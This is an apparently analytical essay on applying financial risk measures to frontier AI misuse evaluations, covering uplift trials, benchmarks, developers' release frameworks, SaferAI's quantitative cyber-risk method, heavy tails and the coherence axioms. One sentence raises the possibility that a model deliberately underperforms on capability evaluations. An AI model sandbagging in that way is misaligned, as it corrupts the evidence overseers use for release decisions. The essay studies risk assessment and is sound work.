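# Coherent and convex risk measures for frontier AI misuse evaluations: what they can and cannot tell a developer

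## Background: the release decision, the evidence and the idea of a risk measure

A risk measure is a rule that assigns one number to an uncertain loss, so that someone can compare the number with a limit. Banks use such rules to decide how much capital to hold against trading positions. Coherent risk measures satisfy four consistency conditions, and convex risk measures, a wider family, satisfy a weaker set. Mathematicians developed the theory of both for finance, starting in the late 1990s. Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, face a similar problem. Before they release a model, they must judge whether people could use it to cause harm on a very large scale, and nearly all their evidence comes from tests that stop well short of the harm itself.

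### The decision

A developer with a newly trained model can release it to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, add safeguards first, or keep it inside the company. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that detect requests about hacking and hand them to a weaker model. Vetted customers can get exemptions from the biological classifiers, and one life-sciences company may have up to 10,000 of them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was then slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities.

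Misuse here means a person using the model to do harm. Developers separately assess the risk that a model pursues harmful ends of its own. People already attempt misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. No one has yet caused a mass-casualty event by misusing a model, so a developer has no record of past losses.

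### What the tests report

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here in areas where misuse could cause mass harm. Developers rely on three main types, all of which appear in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's older models.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, are the cheapest kind of evidence to collect. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a multiple-choice virology test with images, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio, compared with 22.1% for human experts. Two longer tasks cover the process of acquiring a pathogen from end to end. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one of them, above Anthropic's cut-off of 0.8 for requiring stronger safeguards.

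In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Deloitte consultants with a background in biosecurity questioned Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, over three days, using both its ordinary version and one that does not refuse. They concluded, in words rather than numbers, that the model substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon, but still made critical errors that would prevent many actors from succeeding.

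The third type is the uplift study, a controlled trial. Uplift is how much using the model increases an attacker's chance of success, reach or number of attempts. A trial cannot observe this directly, so it measures a stand-in. In Anthropic's trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans. The group with Claude scored 63% (±13 points) and the control group scored 25%. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times, just under its cut-off of 2.8. All the participants made critical mistakes. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the stronger Opus 4.6, because it reserves these expensive studies for models below the frontier, where it still has to work out which level of safeguards a model needs.

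### From many tests to one verdict

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Once a model reaches either threshold, its developer should make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but does not commit to it unconditionally.

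Neither threshold includes a probability. A footnote comes closest to giving the size of the harm, putting the harm from novel weapons at the level of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also declines to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, arguing that AI is changing too fast. The policy instead sets out a procedure. Every three to six months, the company's subject experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. For each threat, the report must address the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The procedure includes no formula for combining test results.

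In February 2026, Anthropic stated its conclusions in words, rating the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. Its second Risk Report, published on 14 August, disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered some of its contractors' traffic for eleven months from May 2025, as The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. He reports that Anthropic now rates biological risk as low but not negligible and has retroactively changed February's "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) traces that revision to the gap in the classifiers; the February models' scores had not changed.

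The August report gives some probabilities for novel weapons. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds also at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz cites overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would correspond to about ten such actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. He thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of use, and he distrusts a high-end estimate that comes from a model its makers describe as especially uncertain.

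So the verdict is mostly verbal, with rough numbers behind one part of it, although Anthropic says on its website that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Mowshowitz complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and that matters when people disagree about a rating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed a different chapter of the February report, on AI that automates research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". METR criticised the reasoning but had no figure to dispute.

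OpenAI also uses categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards to use. For Astra, OpenAI combined its test results with expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in hacking. That conclusion does not include a probability. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It includes risk tiers and a "systemic risk acceptance determination", but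 the older framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar in outline. It defines "critical capability levels" in words, and the company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is getting close to one.

### What a pass or a fail leaves open

In the uplift trial, Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below the cut-off of 2.8. But the margin of 13 points puts the score of the group with Claude anywhere from 50% to 76%. If the control group's 25% is exact, the uplift lies between 2.0 and about 3.0, a range that includes the cut-off. The stronger Opus 4.6 cleared the cut-off on the longer virology task. A developer who has only passes and fails must decide which of these results counts for more, and the tests provide no way to weigh them.

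More precise results would not close the gap, because an uplift of 2.53 is a ratio of marks for written plans, not a measure of harm. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people would try, how many of them would fail in the laboratory anyway, how often the classifiers would stop them and how far a disease would spread. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, that experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and that its tests use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones for safety. Mowshowitz adds that a modest speed-up worries him much less than a model that lets people do what they otherwise could not, and a ratio of average marks can hide that difference.

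Benchmarks could overstate or understate the risk. A model might do well on every benchmark and still be little use to someone struggling with a real culture. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessors create a false sense of security by relying too much on the need for hands-on knowledge and on inadequate benchmarks. A benchmark can also stop being informative. Every model that Anthropic lists beats the human experts on the SecureBio virology test, so the company now reports the results only to track the trend.

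A developer still has to convert test results into estimates of the likelihood and size of attacks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this with a simple model built on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The model's output is an estimate of likelihood and size rather than a pass or a fail, and describing it requires some terminology.

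### Loss, distribution, mean, quantile, tail

The loss here is the harm that follows from a release over a stated period, measured in one stated unit, such as deaths within a year. Nobody knows the loss beforehand, so the analyst treats it as a random quantity and assigns a probability to each possible size. The sizes and their probabilities together make up the loss distribution. The two distributions below are invented, with probabilities chosen for easy arithmetic rather than realism.

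| Deaths in the year | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90.999% |
| 100 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.001% |
| **Mean** | 19 | 19 |
| **99% quantile** | 100 | 100 |
| **99.9% quantile** | 1,000 | 100 |

The mean, or expected loss, is the sum of each loss times its probability. For release A, that is 9% of 100 plus 1% of 1,000, or 19 deaths. For release B, it is 9% of 100 plus 0.001% of a million, also 19 deaths. In a passage of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic uses a mean when it observes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the February report, Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. A 1% annual chance of that much harm is an expected loss of $160 billion a year for one country.

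The 99% quantile is the smallest level that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. It is 100 deaths for both releases. The releases differ in the tail, the part of the distribution beyond some high level, where the losses are large and the probabilities small. The 99.9% quantile is ten times higher for A than for B, but the largest possible loss is a thousand times higher for B than for A. All of these figures are correct, and a developer who wants a single number has to choose among them or find a better one.

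### Where risk measures came from

Banks faced this choice in the 1990s. A large bank holds thousands of trading positions, and its managers and regulators wanted one figure for how much it could lose. J.P. Morgan published its method, RiskMetrics, in 1994. Two years later the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank regulation, agreed to let banks use internal models to calculate their capital for market risk, based on the 99% quantile of losses over ten days, which is known in finance as value at risk. The mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath objected that value at risk can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than its parts, and in 1999 they set out conditions that they thought any sensible measure should meet. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied relaxed those conditions in 2002. The practical question was how much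 capital the holder of a risky position must add before a regulator should accept it. An AI developer cannot make a pandemic acceptable by setting money aside, but it can ask whether the number for a release is under a limit and, if not, how much of the loss the safeguards would have to remove.

### The question and the order of work

The question is what this theory can offer a developer who has scattered evidence about rare, catastrophic misuse and must decide on a release. The steps have to follow a certain order because each needs the result of the one before. The developer defines the loss, builds its distribution from the evaluation scores, works out what the axioms require of losses like these, and then chooses a measure. The developer next checks whether the tail is so heavy that the measure becomes infinite, and whether a limited number of tests is enough to estimate it at all. After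 that, the developer has to combine biological, cyber and other kinds of misuse, and allow for probabilities that are unknown or that shift when attackers respond to the decision. Setting a limit and comparing the result with it makes sense only after these steps. Losses are positive throughout, so a larger number is worse. The founding papers in finance use net worth instead, so their signs are reversed.

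## Defining the loss and building its distribution from evaluation scores

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which must be expressed in units of harm and likelihood. To turn a score into that output, a developer has to define the loss and then estimate the probability of each size of loss once attackers have an AI model with that score.

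### What counts as the loss

The unit matters because a risk measure adds losses together, and deaths can't be added to dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) measure cyber harm in US dollars, although they acknowledge that an attack on critical infrastructure can also kill people. An analyst who works in dollars has to put a dollar value on each life, while one who counts only deaths leaves out an attack that bankrupts thousands of firms and kills nobody. The AI company xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. This threshold needs no conversion because either condition is enough to meet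 it. To add deaths and damage together, an analyst would need a conversion rate, and treating xAI's two conditions as equivalent would value a life at $10 million.

The period over which losses are counted can matter even more. Suppose a release creates a 0.5% chance each year of one particular catastrophe, and no other harm. Because that chance is below 1%, the 99% quantile of the yearly loss is zero. Over ten years the chance is 4.9%, so the 99% quantile of the ten-year loss is the full loss from the catastrophe, even though the model and its attackers are the same. SaferAI works with a single year, while Anthropic estimates the chance per decade that someone uses a novel weapon, so the two could not go into one calculation without adjustment. The period also affects which events are worth modelling. SaferAI's researchers admit a bias towards familiar kinds of attack and defend it partly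 by arguing that new kinds will make up little of the risk over the next twelve months. That defence is much weaker for a developer who publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it run, because the developer can never take them back.

Some of the harm would happen without AI, so the analyst also has to decide whether to count all of it or only the part that a model adds. The added part depends on the baseline, which is the world without the model. Jackson and colleagues object that most developers' frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. Comparing with existing systems can hide a series of small increases in risk. If each of five releases raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 20% relative to the release before, each increase looks modest, but the chance ends up about two and a half times as high.

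SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, so comparing against it captures the accumulated effect of many releases. It doesn't isolate the effect of a single release, because attackers who can't get one company's model may use another's. I expect most disputes about "marginal risk" are disagreements about which baseline to use.

 

A developer needs to know both the total harm, to compare it with what society will tolerate, and the difference in harm between releasing and withholding the model, to see how much its decision can change that total.

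A baseline loss of zero creates a separate problem. SaferAI reports its results as ratios of the loss with AI to the loss without it, and this ratio is undefined when the loss without AI is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, which they assume does not happen now. To model it, an analyst has to invent a number of attackers, whereas for an existing crime the analyst could scale a known number. Bioterrorism by novices is much closer to this example than ransomware is.

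Lastly, the analyst must specify whose loss is being measured. Touzet and colleagues set aside ISO 31000, a common standard for organisational risk management, partly because the risk from advanced AI extends beyond the developer to society. The developer's loss and society's loss differ most in the tail. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a pandemic that cost the United States $16 trillion and one that cost a tenth as much would both bankrupt the developer responsible, and the developer's loss would be the same in each. A risk measure applied to that loss therefore couldn't distinguish between the two pandemics, and such differences are the ones that matter for catastrophic misuse. Society's loss is the right input for a release decision, but the analyst must also say which society, since the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 covers only one country.

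### From a benchmark score to dollars

SaferAI published a six-step method for estimating such losses in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of each kind of misuse as a product:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

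In a hypothetical example, 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. With an AI model available, the number of groups rises to 300, each makes 60 attempts a year, 3% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $120,000 of damage. Because the factors multiply, the expected loss more than triples to $64.8 million a year, even though no factor rises by more than half.

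The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cybercrime, the researchers list enough of each to make about 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with.

They then break each attack into steps. The cyber study takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and collecting data. Where an attacker must complete every step, the analyst multiplies the steps' chances of success, each conditional on the step before. Where any one of several routes is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from one. Finer steps are easier to match with a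 benchmark, but with each split the analyst must also specify particular routes, and will miss some real ones.

The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports, police and industry figures, and expert review. The evidence is often poor. For three steps of a ransomware attack on a small business, the researchers estimated the chance of success at 50% (range 20% to 90%), 70% (25% to 90%) and 90% (75% to 95%), and rated the source material for all three as weak. An attacker would get through all three steps about 4% of the time if each chance lay at the bottom of its range and 77% of the time if each lay at the top, a twentyfold spread from three of the scenario's twelve probabilities.

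Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying those same three estimates and sending them to an expert, who objected to each. They take this as a sign that the process works, at least for cybercrime. But the test used only one reviewer, who knew in advance that some values might be false. For one step he suggested 60%, when the original estimate was 50% and the false one was 85%. He could tell that a number was badly wrong, but the test gives little reason to think he could have caught an error of ten percentage points.

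For evidence about AI, the researchers prefer benchmarks to red-teaming and uplift studies, which are more informative but cost more and go out of date with each new model. A usable benchmark must leave room for models to score higher, consist of realistic tasks, and allow those tasks to be ranked by difficulty. The virology test on which every model listed by Anthropic beats the experts would fail the first condition. For cybercrime, two benchmarks met the conditions: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

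In the fifth step, experts estimate how the score relates to the loss. Each expert looks at a benchmark task and assumes that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. The expert then estimates how likely attackers with that model would be to succeed at a given step of the attack, and how many groups would try. The expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analyst fills in the values between them. Each answer includes a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies in the range. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and answer again. This format is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way to collect expert judgement, and is meant to reduce overconfidence. The process is slow, and a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. One ransomware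 scenario needed 50 such estimates from each expert in each round.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves some of the links between factors, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to do well. Many runs produce a distribution for each scenario and each level of AI capability.

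### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states and include ransomware against small and large firms and sabotage of infrastructure. Nine of the 43 security specialists they approached agreed to take part in the Delphi study, which covered only the ransomware attack on small businesses. To estimate the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security expert. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

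With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from phishing by amateurs rose the most. Expected losses rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it raised the success rate or the damage. The researchers found no clear tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

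The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the expected loss fell. This was partly because the simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the fall was also partly an artefact of the method, because the language model replaced wide baseline ranges, skewed towards high values, with narrower and more even ones. Suppose a factor has a low value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a high value of 20. SaferAI's formula for the mean adds the low value, four times the best guess and the high value, then divides by six, which gives 4.8. If the range narrows to between 1.5 and 3 and the best guess stays at 2, the mean falls to 2.1. Reducing the high value has more than halved the expected loss, even though the attackers are no less dangerous.

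The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They agreed more closely on probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed one. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's should presumably also give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

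The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. In the one scenario where a comparison is possible, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times as high as the model's. A small share of very high draws pulled the mean of the humans' distribution above the middle half of the results. Nobody has checked whether the same gap exists in the eight scenarios without human estimates, but if it does, those scenarios understate the effect of AI.

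The study also assumes that every attacker has full use of the model, with no working safeguards. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that determined attackers can bypass most safeguards, and suggest that a later version could multiply by the chance that an attacker gains access. This factor is essential for a release decision because the developer can change the safeguards. It should multiply only the harm that AI adds. In the invented example above, AI raises the loss from $20 million to $64.8 million. Safeguards that stop 19 in 20 attackers from getting any help would reduce it to about $22.2 million. Multiplying the whole loss by one twentieth would give $3.2 million, which is too low because the safeguards would not prevent the $20 million loss that occurs without AI.

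The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the results are good enough for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. That advice is sensible, but a developer who uses a risk measure to compare a release with a limit needs an absolute number, and the researchers are least confident in the absolute level of their results.

### How the model fixes the tail in advance

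Each simulation run produces a distribution that describes the experts' uncertainty about the *average* yearly loss. Applying a risk measure directly to this distribution would be a serious mistake, because the distribution does not describe how much the loss varies from year to year.

Suppose ten groups each make one attempt a year to start a pandemic, a success kills a million people, and experts put the chance of success between 0.05% and 0.2%. The expected loss is then between 5,000 and 20,000 deaths a year, and no quantile of the simulated distribution can exceed 20,000. In almost every actual year, however, nobody would die, and about once in 50 to 200 years a million people would. The 99.9% quantile of the actual yearly loss is therefore a million deaths, at least fifty times the simulated figure.

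The shortcut causes less error in the domain SaferAI built the method for. When criminals make many thousands of attacks a year, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the year's total is close to its average, provided that no single attack can dominate it. Luck does not cancel out in this way for rare catastrophes, but a simulation with two levels can account for it. The outer level draws a set of factors, as before, and the inner level uses them to simulate a year, with a random number of successful attacks and a random amount of damage from each. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the first version simple.

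Even with two levels, the shape of the damage distribution would matter. SaferAI uses Beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions, which are rescaled Beta distributions, for quantities. Both have a fixed maximum. SaferAI chose them because they are flexible and because their bounds rule out impossible values, which is a good reason for probabilities. For damage, however, the maximum comes from fitting a curve to what experts called the highest plausible value, not from a physical limit.

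The table compares a PERT distribution with a power law for the damage from a single attack, in millions of dollars. Under the power law, the chance of exceeding a given amount falls only gradually as the amount grows. In both distributions, $1 million is the minimum and the most likely value, and the 95% quantile is $10 million.

| Damage per attack ($ million) | PERT | Power law |
|---|---|---|
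| Most likely value | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 10 |
| 99% quantile | 13 | 34 |
| 99.9% quantile | 16 | 202 |
| Largest possible value | 21 | no limit |

An expert's best guess of $1 million and high value of $10 million would not help an analyst choose between the two curves, whose means also agree. But at the 99.9% level, one curve gives an answer more than twelve times the other's, entirely because of the analyst's choice of curve. The power law here has a tail index of about 1.3; if the index were 1 or below, the mean would be infinite.

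Missing routes have a similar effect. When several routes lead to the same harm, modellers usually add a "leak", a small probability for all the routes they have not listed. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. That may not matter much for common crimes, but the rarer the catastrophe, the more of its probability may lie in unlisted routes. If two listed routes each succeed 10% of the time, the combined chance is 19%, and a leak of 0.5% raises it only to 19.4%. If each succeeds 0.1% of the time, the same leak raises the combined chance from 0.2% to 0.7%.

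The method also omits some dependencies between factors. It doesn't directly link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although better odds would presumably attract more of them. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful, with ten attackers who each succeed 10% of the time, or nearly useless, with two who each succeed 2% of the time. The expected number of successes is 0.52, but an analyst who averages the number of attackers and the success rates separately, then multiplies, gets 0.36.

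An error in the evaluations would be worse, because it would affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the score is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if included as a parameter, would outweigh all the others.

Nearly all of these choices shrink the tail. The researchers say their approach probably underestimates total risk when the distributions have fat tails, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. In the cyber study, they name damage per attack as the factor most likely to need this. A low value from a risk measure applied to this kind of output would therefore be weak evidence of safety, because the modelling had already removed most of what the measure is meant to detect.

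### Other routes from evidence to loss

Other researchers have tried to improve particular steps in this chain. GovAI's bioterrorism model, for example, starts from an uplift result. As Murray and colleagues describe this work, its author supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist becomes. This avoids inferring real ability from puzzle scores, the least secure step in SaferAI's chain, but it requires someone to run the uplift study or assume its result.

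Jackson and colleagues concentrate on combining different kinds of evidence, and propose using Bayesian networks to do it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. One variable might be the quality of the malicious code that a model writes. The analyst starts from expert opinion and weights it as though it came from a certain number of past cases. Suppose an expert puts the chance of professional-quality code at 10%, with a weight of 20 cases, which counts as 2 successes in 20. If red-teamers then get professional-quality code in 4 of 10 trials, the total is 6 in 30, and the estimate rises to 20%. A developer could use this method to combine the conflicting results from the last section without deciding which test overrules the rest.

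Jackson and colleagues present Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which they think usually needs more historical data. But the two methods can be used together, as in SaferAI's models, which are Bayesian networks computed with Monte Carlo simulation. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the network needs constant upkeep, that experts disagree, and that security companies, whose reports supply much of the data, have a commercial interest in overstating threats. The network's output is also a problem for risk measures, which need numerical losses. The suggested final states are labels such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable", each with a probability, so an analyst would have to assign a size of loss to each one and again model a tail for "Intolerable".

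Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address the missing routes. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet, and they want to move as many as possible out of the last group. One team writes detailed stories of disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much it would cost. Their precedent is an exercise in which a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened, a car bomb in Atlanta containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specified the street corner and the direction of the wind.

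The expected yearly loss from each story is its yearly rate multiplied by the average loss per occurrence. An analyst who skips the exercise and would have noticed only a fraction π of the imagined risk underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) times the rate times the average loss. For example, a disaster that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year. An analyst who accounts for only a fifth of that risk underestimates it by 800 deaths a year.

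This result uses the underwriters' figures as the standard of comparison, but nobody can check those figures against a disaster that has not occurred. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the figures but assume that they average to zero. They also warn that people who have imagined a lot may become overconfident about what they have missed. Their mathematics requires the average cost to be finite and the cost distribution to have a moment-generating function. The second requirement, in the usual sense of the term, excludes power laws like the one in the table. Still, separating rate from cost is useful because an analyst with the rate and a full cost distribution, rather than an average cost, can simulate individual years. SaferAI's published output does not allow this.

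Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a distribution from something similar that has data and adding an assumed tail. In his example, AI takes over parts of a delivery business. Picking goods in the warehouse becomes faster on average, but the picking time has a 2% chance of being drawn from a power law, which represents a rare and drastic breakdown. This example concerns accidents. For misuse, an analyst might borrow the losses from past cyber incidents or the deaths from past epidemics.

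When AI took over all three stages of the business in Perrier's model, the 95% quantile of the total cost fell from 42.84 to 30.58, but expected shortfall, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, rose from 50.45 to 63.09. A manager would have judged the change an improvement by the quantile but a deterioration by expected shortfall. These figures come from a toy model and are not evidence about real deliveries. The heavy tail was an assumption Perrier built into the model, while SaferAI's choice of curve excluded one.

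He also ran a second version, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and a failure at one stage can affect the next. In that version the 95% quantile rose as well, from 91.44 to 166.60. The same business with the same kind of automation therefore looks safer or more dangerous at the 95% level depending on how the modeller connects its parts, and a developer who received only one of these models could not know that.

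### Why quantify anyway

One reason to prefer verbal ratings is that "low" doesn't suggest precision. Another is that people give numbers too much weight once they exist, as Touzet and colleagues warn. They still favor quantitative estimates because numbers make it possible to compare scenarios, weigh harm against benefit, find the step where AI helps attackers most, and state how uncertain the estimate is. They don't argue that quantitative estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

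The strongest argument for quantifying the risk seems to be that it shows where experts disagree. Two experts can both call a risk "low" when one means a chance of one in fifty and the other means one in twenty thousand, or they can argue about the word when they agree about everything else. If they have to estimate SaferAI's four factors, they find out whether they differ about the number of attackers or about the damage. Quantifying the risk also exposed the defects described in the last few pages. We could not show that a bounded curve lowers the 99.9% quantile by a factor of twelve if nobody had written the curve down. A committee that gives a verbal rating may well neglect the tail just as much, but no outsider could demonstrate it.

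People can also notice when a numerical estimate is wrong. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in the number of attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for security companies to see in their data, and say a model that predicted a tenfold increase in damage would need review if no increase appeared. This test is imperfect because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and it is hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of capability.

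For biological weapons, the check is much weaker. The absence of attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline can be, but it cannot distinguish a yearly chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. Researchers can, however, test the intermediate steps. SaferAI hopes to register predictions for the results of cyber uplift studies before anyone runs them, and a developer could do the same with trials like Anthropic's. That would show whether the experts can predict how much a model helps a novice with a plan or a laboratory task. Estimates of how many people would try an attack, and how many would die if one of them succeeded, would still rest on judgement, and these numbers determine the tail of the loss distribution.

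## The axioms and what each one asks of misuse losses

Many rules can turn an uncertain loss into one number, and some give absurd answers. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) excludes many of the absurd ones with four conditions, or axioms. The paper deals with financial positions, where losses are sums of money and more money can cover them. Each axiom therefore needs a new justification before a developer applies it to deaths.

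### From acceptable positions to a number

The theory starts with a decision about what to allow. A regulator picks out the positions it would accept, and these make up the acceptance set. The risk of any position is then the smallest amount of cash that would bring it into the set. With losses counted as positive, adding cash means subtracting a fixed amount from the loss in every state, where a state is one complete account of how events could turn out:

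ρ(L) = the smallest m for which the loss L − m is acceptable

Suppose a developer accepts any release with an expected loss of at most 20 deaths a year. A release with an expected loss of 50 has a risk of 30, because the loss would have to be 30 deaths lower in every state before the developer accepted it. A release with an expected loss of 19 has a risk of −1, because the developer would still accept it if the loss were one death higher in every state.

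For an acceptance set to make sense, a developer who accepts one release must also accept any other that does no more harm in any state. Heath and Ku (2004), in *Pareto Equilibria with Coherent Measures of Risk*, also require the set to be convex (any weighted average of two acceptable positions is acceptable) and to include its boundary. The set cannot be empty or contain every position.

The construction also works in reverse. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) shows that the positions with a risk of zero or less form an acceptance set that gives back the same risk measure. Choosing the set is therefore equivalent to choosing the formula. This is convenient for a company because its managers are more likely to have opinions about whether a particular release was acceptable than about axioms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks already describe what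 is acceptable, but in phrases like "sufficiently minimized", which can't be converted into a number.

The table gives the four axioms and a fifth, convexity, that came later. L₁ and L₂ are two uncertain losses.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every state, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A release that never does more harm never gets a higher number |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | If c more people die in every state, the risk rises by c |
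| Positive homogeneity | ρ(tL) = tρ(L) for any t ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their risks |
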